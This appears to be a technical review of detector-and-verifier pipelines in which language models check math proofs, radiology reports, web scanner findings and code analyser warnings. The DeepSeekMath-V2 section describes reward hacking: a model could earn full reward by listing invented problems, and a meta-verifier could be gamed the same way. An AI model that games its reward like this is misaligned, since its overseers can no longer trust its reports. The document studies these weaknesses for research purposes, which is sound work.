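Across all the tools, wrong program points account for 63.3% of the false findings and truncated context for 14.6%. IRIS on GPT-4 produced almost half of the LLM-based tools' false findings, but wrong program points still make up 64% of the rest. The labelling order inflates this category somewhat, because Codex checked for a wrong program point first and assigned the first cause that applied. A finding that also overlooked a safeguard therefore counted only as a wrong program point. People checked Codex's choice of cause in 425 cases and found it right in 88% of them.

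A later verifier could correct errors from some of these causes more easily than others. Errors from truncated context should be among the easier ones, if the verifier can read more than the detector did. For example, Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could return early without releasing memory. The function's caller releases that memory, so a verifier that read the caller could dismiss the warning. A verifier that saw only the detector's excerpt would probably make the same mistake.

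Safeguards are often visible in code that the detector has already read, and a verifier asked about one specific path may catch a safeguard that the broad search overlooked. This isn't reliable, though. RepoAudit and IRIS already have a model re-check the paths they find, and their results still include missed safeguards.

To rule out an error that depends on impossible control flow, the verifier may need facts about how the program is built. When analyzing the text editor Vim, a detector combined two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, into a single sequence of events, although no build of Vim contains both. A verifier could establish this from the build files or by compiling the program, but might miss it if given only the two functions.

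Wrong program points are harder to repair, because the verifier may accept the detector's premise. IRIS wrongly marked Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation. A verifier that checks whether outside data can reach the call will correctly find that it can, and keep the false finding. To reject it, the verifier has to check whether the call is dangerous. Li and colleagues note that existing add-on checks mostly test whether a path through the code is possible. Impossible control flow, ignored conditions and ignored types together are the main cause of only about 7% of the LLM-based tools' false findings, so even a perfect path check might leave most of them in place.

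A better detector can avoid some of these mistakes. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, the number of warnings per project fell from 232 to 22, and the share that were false fell from 98% to 79%. But IRIS also found fewer of the 105 known vulnerabilities, 33 instead of 43.

### The price of a wide search

Each extra proposal gives the verifier more work. On the 200 Hard2Verify solutions, OSVerify's detector made about 1,190 search calls and proposed 672 errors, or just over three per solution. Each proposal received 16 verdicts, and Nie and colleagues estimate that verification used 49% of all input and output tokens, compared with 28% for splitting the proofs and 23% for searching them.

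A wide search also gives invented errors more chances to survive. OSVerify rejects a proof if the verifier confirms a single serious error in it. If the detector proposes $m$ false errors in a valid proof, and each independently passes the verifier with probability $f$, the chance of wrongly rejecting the proof is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

At the 20% pass-through rate used in the earlier examples, the chance that at least one false proposal passes the verifier is 49% with three false proposals and 89% with ten. Keeping it at 5% would require a pass-through rate of 1.7% with three and 0.5% with ten. Merging duplicates helps, but if the system doesn't recognise a reworded copy, the verifier checks the same invented error again and may accept it.

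Nie and colleagues also tested a wide search with no separate verifier. A model judged each whole proof 16 times, and a single objection was enough to reject it. On both the Putnam problems and the research problems, this rule rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs with each of the two models they tried. But on Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini rejected no valid proofs and caught 83% of the flawed ones, so the share of valid proofs rejected depends heavily on which proofs are being checked.

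False findings are often not independent, because one misunderstanding can produce many. CodeQL, a traditional analyser, issued 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in the multimedia project GPAC. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's programmers don't check the results of functions that never return a null pointer in the way GPAC uses them. A verifier given this convention could dismiss those warnings, three quarters of the total, but without it might pass thousands of copies of the same mistake.

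## The verifier: judging one finding at a time

Developers add a verifier because they assume a model can check a named error more reliably than it can find one. The detector has to search a long proof for anything that might be wrong, while the verifier only has to decide a specific question, such as whether a particular line divides by zero. Nie and colleagues, who built OSVerify on this idea, cite earlier research in which language models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it once they knew where it was. Liu, one of the system's developers, adds that human referees also suspect a step first and then check whether the error is real and fatal.

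The earlier research doesn't settle the matter, because those models were told where a real error was. A verifier also receives invented errors, often with a plausible argument, and has to reject them.

### Three labels

OSVerify's verifier (the "error validator" in the paper) receives the problem, the complete proof, the part of the proof that the detector was reading, and one proposed error. It explains its reasoning briefly and ends with one of three labels:

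- **Not real.** The finding misreads the proof, attacks a claim the proof doesn't make, or rests on a faulty argument.
- **Minor.** The finding is correct, but it is no reason to reject the proof.
- **Substantial.** The finding is a valid reason to reject the proof.

Only the last label counts against the proof. A correct but harmless objection is therefore as much a false alarm as an invented one.

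The detector is instructed to flag doubtful steps, and the verifier's instructions are nearly the opposite. The verifier's prompt includes the line "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL", meaning that rejecting a valid proof does more harm than passing a flawed one. Before confirming a mathematical objection, the verifier must restate the exact claim under attack and check that any counterexample meets all the claim's conditions.

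One of the solutions in the Hard2Verify benchmark shows what this involves. The problem concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution claims that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle. Suppose a detector objects and offers a counterexample: a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is split into two by a vertical cut. The cut stops at the middle of the square. That point is a corner of the two lower rectangles but not of the upper one, so the counterexample respects the problem's condition and the claim is false. The rest of the solution depends on the claim, which makes the error substantial. If the detector had offered a drawing in which four rectangles met at a point, the verifier would have had to answer "not real", because the problem rules such drawings out. (The benchmark's expert annotators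 had marked this solution as valid. Nie and colleagues relabelled it and four others after re-examining the data.)

Whether an error is minor or substantial depends on a written standard that differs between benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, leaving out a non-trivial argument is a substantial error. On FirstProof-Eval, which contains solutions to problems from mathematicians' own research, the verifier has to accept an expert's sketch, so the same omission is minor if the sketch gives a coherent route to the result.

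When a strong model judges whole proofs, a large share of its false alarms come from overrating the severity of minor issues. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A verifier that checked only whether each objection was true might have confirmed many of these objections.

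### From sixteen verdicts to one decision

A single verdict is noisy, so OSVerify asks for 16 on each proposed error. The share that say "substantial" is the error's score, and the highest-scoring error decides the fate of the proof. If $p(e)$ is the score of error $e$, the score of the whole proof is

$$s = \max_{e}\, p(e),$$

and the system rejects the proof if $s$ reaches a chosen threshold. A proof with no proposed errors scores zero and passes.

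Suppose the detector proposes three errors in a proof, and they receive 2, 5 and 14 "substantial" verdicts out of 16. The proof's score is the highest of the three, 14/16, because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. An average would give 7/16, and a detector could make a flawed proof look better by adding trivial objections.

More verdicts don't help against a false finding that the verifier keeps confirming, and under this rule one such finding is enough to reject a valid proof. With a threshold of 14 out of 16 and independent verdicts, a false finding has about a 0.2% chance of causing a rejection if the verifier confirms it half the time, and a 96% chance if the verifier confirms it 95% of the time.

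A stricter limit on false alarms requires more verdicts. Nie and colleagues measured the share of flawed proofs in FirstProof-Eval that OSVerify could catch without rejecting any valid one. Increasing the number of verdicts per error from 10 to 30 raised that share from 39% to 57% with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 14% to 52% with GPT-5-mini. Under such a limit, the valid proof with the highest score sets the threshold for all the others, so noise in that one score can greatly affect how many flawed proofs are caught.

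### Is checking really easier than finding?

Nie and colleagues tested the assumption directly on FirstProof-Eval. They had gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions and then proposed errors, with 15 votes each time, and used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the votes separated good from bad. For whole solutions, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed solution gets more votes for rejection than a randomly chosen valid one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

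The gap is large, but the two figures come from different items and different labels. People labeled which solutions were valid, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled which proposed errors were substantial. The two models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. The detector may also have proposed many errors that are easy to dismiss, which would raise the second figure without helping on the hard cases. If the detector never found the error in a flawed solution, that solution still counts in the first figure but contributes no real error to the second.

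Another experiment narrowed the question without naming an error. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, asked GPT-5.4 mini to judge the solutions in Hard2Verify one step at a time, with the whole solution in view. The model raised fewer false alarms than when it judged all the steps in a single call, but it missed more errors. It needed six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the single call's recall. When the model saw only the problem and the step, it raised more false alarms and missed more errors than when it saw the whole solution.

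A narrow question makes a model more cautious, which suits a verifier, but it doesn't make the model better at detecting errors. The verifier also needs the surrounding text, so OSVerify supplies the complete proof with every finding.

### Results at the same limit on false alarms

A fairer test is whether the complete system catches more flawed proofs than a simpler method that rejects equally few valid ones. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, which has the same model judge the whole proof 16 times and rejects the proof if enough votes go against it. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

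| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with a trained verifier | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

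The zeros in the first row mean that a single judgement rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof.

FirstProof-Eval contains 59 flawed solutions and 35 valid ones. With gpt-oss-120b, voting leaves about 38 of the flawed solutions for an expert to read, while OSVerify leaves about 25, roughly a third fewer. On the other two benchmarks, the reduction is about half.

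These sets are small and contain especially few valid proofs. A 5% limit allows two wrong rejections among the 50 valid proofs in Putnam100 and one on each of the other benchmarks, so one or two proofs determine the threshold. The 70.4% figure has a standard deviation of 14 points when the verdicts are redrawn. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. With a threshold chosen on separate proofs, OSVerify still caught 45 of the 58 flawed Putnam proofs and rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones.

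OSVerify's advantage over 16 votes doesn't seem to come from making many more calls. On Putnam100, going from 16 to 64 votes changed the share of flawed proofs caught by voting from 41% to 40%, and on FirstProof-Eval it made no difference. With a budget of about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, voting caught 41%, OSVerify 86% and OSVerify with a trained verifier 95%. The budget comparison slightly favors OSVerify, because Nie and colleagues reported its best combination of search depth and number of verdicts at each budget, while voting had only the number of votes to vary, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it.

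The verifier can also improve other detectors. Nie and colleagues added it to the system of Barkallah and colleagues and tested the combination on Hard2Verify. When no valid solutions could be rejected, the combination caught 92.6% of the flawed ones, compared with 83.2% for OSVerify's own detector and verifier and none for voting over the judgements of Barkallah and colleagues' system. When up to 5% of valid solutions could be rejected, the combination caught 94.4% and voting caught 89.6%, so the verifier's advantage over voting was much smaller.

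Nie and colleagues deliberately chose the two models in the table because they were weak by the standards of 2026. They wanted to imitate research problems that a model can't reliably solve, and feared the latest models would simply solve the benchmark problems. Both models also predate Hard2Verify and the First Proof problems, which makes memorised solutions less likely. The choice is sensible, but it means the table doesn't show how much a separate verifier would add to a current model.

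### When every verdict is wrong

Without training, OSVerify on gpt-oss-120b catches none of the flawed proofs in Putnam100 if it may not reject any valid ones. In the test with separately chosen thresholds, it rejected a proof only if some error received all 16 "substantial" votes. It still rejected two valid proofs, both official solutions to competition problems, because in each the verifier had unanimously confirmed an error that wasn't there. Any threshold that accepts those two proofs also accepts every flawed one.

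Training fixed this problem, which more sampling cannot do. Nie and colleagues collected 1,687 proposed errors and labelled each as substantial or not. The 903 errors that the detector had proposed in valid proofs were easy to label, since none of them could be fatal. The other 784 came from flawed proofs, where a proposed error may still be imaginary. For these, they showed an untrained verifier the reference answer and kept an error only if at least three of five verdicts called it substantial. When they skipped this check and treated every error proposed in a flawed proof as real, the trained verifier caught 4.8 percentage points fewer flawed proofs on Putnam100 and 2.3 fewer on FirstProof-Eval.

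They then trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final label was right. It no longer had access to the reference answers. With no valid proofs rejected, the system now caught 85.8% of the flawed proofs in Putnam100, up from none, and 57.8% of those in FirstProof-Eval, up from 50.4%. On FirstProof-Eval, the trained system matched the untrained one's result with about a quarter of the tokens. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, because the detector was already the limiting stage there.

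The large gain on Putnam100 may not carry over to other material. More than half of the training examples came from the same collection of Putnam proofs, though from different problems. In Putnam100, the valid proofs are official solutions and the flawed ones are written by models. If the training proofs were built the same way, the verifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of an official solution. The gain was modest on FirstProof-Eval, which is the better guide because it was not used in training and includes valid proofs written by models.

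### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 recent preprints in which OpenAI presented solutions to central problems in several areas of mathematics. It found a non-trivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed these findings, but the main conclusions still held once the mistakes were corrected.

Liu describes two cases in which other AI reviewers had already approved the text. The first was a proof of a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the draft, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify caught another one that broke the proof.

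The second was a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open in number theory for more than 50 years. Three AI reviewers (Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) had checked an early draft in twelve rounds without objecting to anything. OSVerify then found a mistake that affected three places and suggested repairs. It was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, so its success probably came more from the procedure than from the model.

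These cases are good evidence that OSVerify finds errors that ordinary AI reviews miss. They provide little evidence about false alarms, because neither Nie and colleagues nor Liu report how many other findings the experts had to read and dismiss. The developers also selected these successes, and Liu is an author of the Manin paper. There is some evidence that OSVerify doesn't object to everything. When Nie and colleagues paired it with a system that writes proofs, OSVerify passed the final proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality (a programme that connects number theory and geometry), and experts confirmed all three.

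### Rewarding the right reasons

OSVerify filters out nonexistent errors after the detector reports them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes a way to train a detector to report fewer of them.

The model in question reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means complete and rigorous. Experts had scored the same proofs. In the first version of the training, the reward depended on the format of the answer and on how close the model's score $s'$ came to the experts' score $s$:

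$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems, so a model could earn full marks with invented ones. The weakness mainly affects flawed proofs, because a model that invents a problem in a valid proof would normally score the proof below 1 and lose some of the reward.

The developers therefore had experts grade the lists themselves, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model to predict these grades. This "meta-verifier" checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade became a third factor in the reward:

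$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the factors are multiplied, the others can't make up for a failure on any one of them. For a proof that deserves 0, a correct score with an invented list now earns $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. A score of 0.5 with a list that the meta-verifier fully accepts earns more, $1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, even though the score is slightly wrong.

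On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the model had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the rise may come from lists that the meta-verifier overrates rather than from lists that are more accurate. The meta-verifier also has a version of the original weakness, since its own reward depended on the format and on matching the experts' grade, and it too could reach the right grade for the wrong reasons.

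*AdvancedMathBench* relies more on people to check a verifier's reasons. Experts noted where each of its 888 proofs fails, and a judging model compares the verifier's reasons with those notes instead of looking for errors itself. The judge agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. When verifiers had to give the right reasons as well as the right verdict, the share of flawed proofs they caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across 11 models. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the share fell from 73% to 55%.

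The benchmark's developers also trained one model in two ways, rewarding either the verdict alone or both the verdict and the reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, rewarding the reasons too raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 67.3% to 72.1% and left the share of valid proofs accepted at about 66%. The gain is a few proofs at most, but it is a gain in verdict accuracy, which is measured without the judging model.

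The DeepSeek developers also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. They generated several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. As in OSVerify, the worst confirmed problem determined the result, so a proof received the lowest score that any analysis had given it, provided that enough valid analyses agreed on that score. If the checks confirmed no problem, the proof scored 1. The developers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the developers report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

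### What a verifier may overrule

A verifier that can dismiss findings needs limits on its reasons for doing so. Language models are good at repairing arguments, and a verifier that silently fills a gap may conclude that there was no gap. OSVerify's prompt forbids the verifier to save a flawed proof by turning it into "a different, better answer". Within that limit, the verifier can dismiss any finding, and the proof passes if it dismisses them all.

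Barkallah and colleagues give the second stage a wider task. Their system first has a model rewrite the proof as a series of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. The rewrite can introduce false findings by dropping a step or misstating a claim that was correct in the original. A final stage, the calibrator, therefore receives all the findings, the original proof and the rewrite. It may dismiss a finding if the original contains reasoning that the rewrite lost, but it may not excuse a gap in the original because the rewrite filled it. Unlike OSVerify's verifier, it can also report errors that the earlier stage missed.

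To test how much the calibrator contributes, Barkallah and colleagues told it to accept every finding as true and only identify which step of the original solution each one referred to. Checking the modules without reviewing the findings gave a worse trade-off between precision and recall on Hard2Verify than having a single model read the original solution. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of dismissing false findings, though, because the restricted calibrator also couldn't report errors it found itself.

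With the calibrator at full strength, one run of the system with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors that human referees had identified in 16 research-level proofs, with 77% precision. The single model found 54%, with 76% precision.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026; not the Sun of the web-scanner study) sets the tightest limit on when a verifier may report a flaw. An AI agent splits a proof into steps, marks them all as open, and tries to write out each one in full detail, with a source or a proof for every outside result. If it succeeds, it marks the step as verified. It may mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific problem, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold, and not merely because it couldn't complete a difficult step.

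Each flawed step then goes through what Sun calls flaw confirmation. The agent looks up the relevant definitions and conditions and decides whether the step is wrong as written or only imprecisely worded. If it confirms the flaw, the system rejects the proof at once. Otherwise, the system reopens the step, and the agent must still verify it before the proof can pass. The system also rejects the proof after five rounds without progress. Requiring verification after an objection is overruled protects against a verifier that dismisses real errors too easily, but the system can reject valid proofs when the agent can neither confirm a flaw nor complete the step.

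Sun tested the system on 21 research-level proofs, using a version of Codex based on GPT-5.4. The system rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, with the same verdicts in three separate runs. Two of the three valid proofs it rejected were for the same problem. Both divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts in the field take to be positive but the stated conditions allow to be zero. Flaw confirmation is supposed to catch unstated conventions like this, but it couldn't here because the model had not learned the convention.

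A simpler method, in which the same model read the proof sentence by sentence, also got 18 of the 21 right. It accepted one more valid proof but missed one of the flawed ones. Sun didn't test the system without flaw confirmation, so the effect of that step is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training data included discussions of these problems, which is possible because the proofs and the experts' comments on them were public.

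## What verification removed and what it lost in measured pipelines

Outside mathematics, researchers have tested verifiers on errors in medical reports, web applications and source code. Some verifiers removed most false alarms and lost few real errors. Others raised precision but discarded more real errors than false alarms.

### A radiology pipeline that halved its false alarms

Kim and colleagues sampled 1,000 reports from a public hospital database, 250 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They excluded reports that physicians had marked as erroneous, so any errors left were ones that nobody had flagged. They then ran three designs on the same reports:

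1. OpenAI's o3 model read the whole report, looked for errors and screened out false alarms, all in one prompt.
2. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, first cut the report down to its findings and impression. o3 then did everything else in one prompt, as before.
3. After the same extraction, one call to o3 listed possible errors and a separate call re-examined them.

| Design | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Alerts to read per real error | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
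|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | 16 | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | 13 | $6.85 |
| Extraction, detection, verification | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | 6 | $5.57 |

The third design raised about half as many false alarms as the second and caught every error the other two found. Its gain in precision is statistically significant, but the small differences in errors found are not. Recall is unknown for all three, because the reviewers read only flagged reports.

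The experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's effect either. The second design used a single prompt to find and filter errors, while the third added a verifier and changed the detection prompt so that it only had to list errors. The third design also found an error that the second had missed, which the verifier can't have added because it can only keep or discard findings.

Kim and colleagues report that the verifier ran on 88 candidate errors, but the pipeline also flagged 88 reports in the end. If both figures are right, the verifier removed nothing and the whole improvement came from the new detection prompt. More probably, 88 is the count after verification. In that case they don't report the count before verification, so we can't calculate what share of the candidates the verifier kept.

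The extra stage did not make the pipeline more expensive, because extraction shortened the text that o3 had to read and the verifier ran only where the detector had found something. The savings in model fees were far smaller than the savings in radiologists' time, which Kim and colleagues price at $4.74 a minute. At one minute per alert, fees and reading time together cost about $76 per error found with the first design and $30 with the third. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the remaining alerts may take longer to judge.

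Two radiologists classified a random sample of 30 false alarms from each design. Of the 30 from the third design, 16 were flags on wording that a clinician would accept as equivalent, 13 were claimed contradictions that the report didn't support, and one was an extraction artifact. None came from headers, abbreviations or comparisons between different parts of the body. Kim and colleagues conclude that the verifier removed the structural mistakes and left the ones that need clinical judgement.

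The samples, however, suggest that most of the reduction came from the two kinds of false alarm that still dominate. In estimates scaled up from the samples, alarms about equivalent wording fell from roughly 70 to 39, and unsupported contradictions from roughly 65 to 32. Mismatched body parts and wording slips made up only 2 of the 30 false alarms sampled from the second design, or about 10 of its 151. Samples of 30 are small, but these structural mistakes were too rare to account for the total drop of 77.

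Kim and colleagues repeated the test on two outside collections of 300 chest X-ray reports each. All three designs found two errors in each collection. The third design raised the fewest false alarms, with 13 on the first collection and 17 on the second, compared with 25 and 22 for the first design. Neither difference in precision was significant. On the second collection, whose reports were already clean, extraction without a separate verifier raised 41 false alarms, compared with the first design's 22.

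Precision depended heavily on the model. When the smaller o4-mini replaced o3, the third design's precision on the main set fell to 8.1%, about the same as the second design's with o3. Even at its best, the pipeline raised five false alarms for each real error. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because Kim and colleagues counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm from the images as false alarms.

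### A web scanner cascade that lost more than it removed

In the web-scanner test by Sun and colleagues, the verifier did worse. Even with the best prompt, GLM-4 discarded 16 of the scanner's 70 real vulnerabilities to remove 10 of its 21 false alarms. Precision rose, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \frac{140}{140+21+17} = 0.79 \;\to\; \frac{108}{108+11+33} = 0.71.$$

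GLM-4 judged 64 of the 91 findings correctly. Keeping every finding would have been right 70 times.

#### One verdict for a group of findings

Some of the other set-ups lost even more, partly because of how scanners present their results. Burp Suite, the scanner in the main test, groups findings by page address. It sorted the 91 findings into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones. A verifier that gives one verdict per alert has to keep or discard the real and false findings in it together.

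Sun and colleagues tried six models with several prompts at this level. None removed more than 9 of the 21 false findings, and the best set-up that removed 9 also discarded 25 of the 70 real ones. When GLM-4 gave a separate verdict for each finding, it removed 10 false findings and discarded 22 real ones. A more detailed prompt, which told the model where on the page to look for evidence of each kind of attack, reduced the number of real findings discarded to 16. That improvement could be chance, since the two prompts disagreed on 20 findings and the detailed one was right on 13 of them.

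Judging each finding separately cannot worsen the best achievable result, because a verifier could still give every finding in a group the same verdict. But a model may not use this option well, and the gain here was modest.

Judging findings separately also let the pipeline resend each web request and show the model the new response. With the simpler prompt, the model removed 10 false findings when it saw the new responses and 7 when it saw only the responses the scanner had stored. Resending the requests changed eight verdicts in all, four of them on real vulnerabilities.

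About half of the false findings that the detailed prompt removed were removed because of one instruction, which described an error page from one of the two test applications. Without that instruction, GLM-4 removed only 5 false findings, though it also discarded fewer real ones, 11 instead of 16. Developers would have to write new instructions of this kind for each new application.

#### Results by type of attack

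| Type of vulnerability | Real findings kept | False findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (input that alters a database query) | 5 of 18 | 10 of 12 |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as a script in a visitor's browser) | 13 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Command injection (input that runs as a command on the server) | 18 of 18 | 0 of 4 |
| File inclusion (input that makes the server load a chosen file) | 18 of 18 | 0 of 1 |

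The verifier rejected 23 of the 30 reported SQL injections. These included every false alarm it removed and 13 of the 16 real vulnerabilities it wrongly rejected. The responses contained little evidence for judging these findings, because a database error message can follow a successful attack or a harmless input that happens to contain a fragment of SQL. For cross-site scripting, the text of a response doesn't show whether a browser would run the script.

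The verifier kept all 41 command injection and file inclusion findings, both true and false, so it had no effect on the results for those types. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as effective for them.

Even that result didn't carry over to another scanner. OWASP ZAP found 55 of the vulnerabilities in the same 200 cases and raised 27 false alarms. The verifier kept 48 of those vulnerabilities and 19 of the false alarms. The seven vulnerabilities it discarded were all command injections, which it rejected because the replayed responses showed no output from the command.

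### Filtering warnings from code analysers

Traditional code analysers produce so many false warnings that several groups have tested language models as filters. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers and reviewers had confirmed 105 as real bugs and rejected the other 328, taking 10 to 20 minutes per warning.

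With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 barely distinguished real bugs from false warnings, keeping 83% of the real bugs and 74% of the false warnings. The best results came from LLM4PFA, which uses program analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for execution to reach the reported line, then has the model work out whether they can all be true at once. With LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 kept 88% of the real bugs and only 6% of the false warnings. It lost about 13 bugs and removed about 308 false warnings.

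Du and colleagues emphasise that LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings, depending on the model. The two models that reached 98% also lost the most real bugs. GPT-4o removed about 13 more false warnings than Claude Opus 4 but also lost about 13 more real bugs. Both had an overall accuracy of 93%, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between them.

All four models kept less than the 90% of real bugs that Tencent expects. Du and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to replace only one of the company's two rounds of human review. Live warnings may also be harder to judge than those in the test set, which excluded code with missing context and cases that reviewers couldn't resolve.

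Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested agents that can open files and run commands before deciding. Their main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a planted vulnerability and 1,325 without. Four code analysers together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. SWE-agent, an agent framework running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6.3%, while the same model judging in a single prompt reduced it to 23.0%.

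Xiong and Zhang then ran the same agent on the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%) as false alarms. A developer who saw only the first result would not know that the filter hides these vulnerabilities.

The trade-off was sharper still on 50 warnings from real Java projects. Xiong and Zhang report that agents recognised up to 93.3% of the false warnings. The agent that did so, OpenHands running on GPT-5, removed 28 of 30 false warnings but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. On Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands removed 21 of 31 and dismissed 2 of 19. On DeepSeek Chat, it removed only 12 of 31 but dismissed no real vulnerability. (The totals vary because some runs did not finish.)

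SWE-agent on Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects. Developers had fixed the flaws in this code only after the model's training ended. The agent removed 21 of 22 false warnings and lost one of 28 real ones. With a single prompt, the same model removed only 8 false warnings, even when the prompt contained every file the agent had opened. Searching step by step evidently helped more than adding code to the prompt. But the set was fairly easy, because at least 12 of the 22 false warnings claimed that a variable was never used, which a simple search can disprove.

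The table compares the pipelines. The last column gives the factor by which the verifier multiplies the odds that a finding is real, calculated as retention divided by the pass-through rate. The counts for Du and colleagues and for the OWASP Benchmark are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Pipeline | Real findings kept | False findings removed | False removed per real one lost | Odds multiplied by |
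|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Burp Suite | 54 of 70 | 10 of 21 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, OWASP ZAP | 48 of 55 | 8 of 27 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Du and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, basic prompt | 87 of 105 | 85 of 328 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Du and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA | 92 of 105 | 308 of 328 | 24 | 14 |
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP Benchmark, SWE-agent on Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,097 of 1,411 | 1,220 of 1,303 | 4 | 12 |
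| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects, OpenHands on GPT-5 | 6 of 18 | 28 of 30 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects, OpenHands on Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ projects, SWE-agent on Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 21 | 21 |

On the real Java projects, GPT-5 raised the odds that a remaining warning was real by more than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so its output was more precise, but it also discarded two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. By the break-even rule, GPT-5 is the better choice only for a team that cares little about missed flaws. The basic prompt at Tencent removed five false warnings for each bug it lost. This was only somewhat better than discarding warnings at random, which would have removed three per lost bug because the set contained three times as many false warnings as real bugs.

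### Why verifiers dismiss real errors

To confirm a bug, a verifier needs to find one way of running the program that triggers it. To dismiss a warning, it has to rule out every way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, argue that a model's explanation can't establish this, however plausible it sounds. (Their study is separate from the project-scale comparison by Li, Jiang and colleagues.)

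In one example, an LLM filter and human reviewers both dismissed a warning about a real bug in an Android audio driver. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that writes to a list of 16 entries. The warning looks false because the check sits directly above the loop. However, the value is a 64-bit number that the program shortens to 32 bits after the check. A large negative number passes the check but can become 17 when shortened, which makes the loop write past the end of the list.

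Li, Zhou and colleagues compared several filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. When a program analyser made it, the system discarded none and removed 102 of the 160 false warnings. The GPT-5.5 filters were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate, because they removed more of the false warnings, which outnumbered the bugs four to one.

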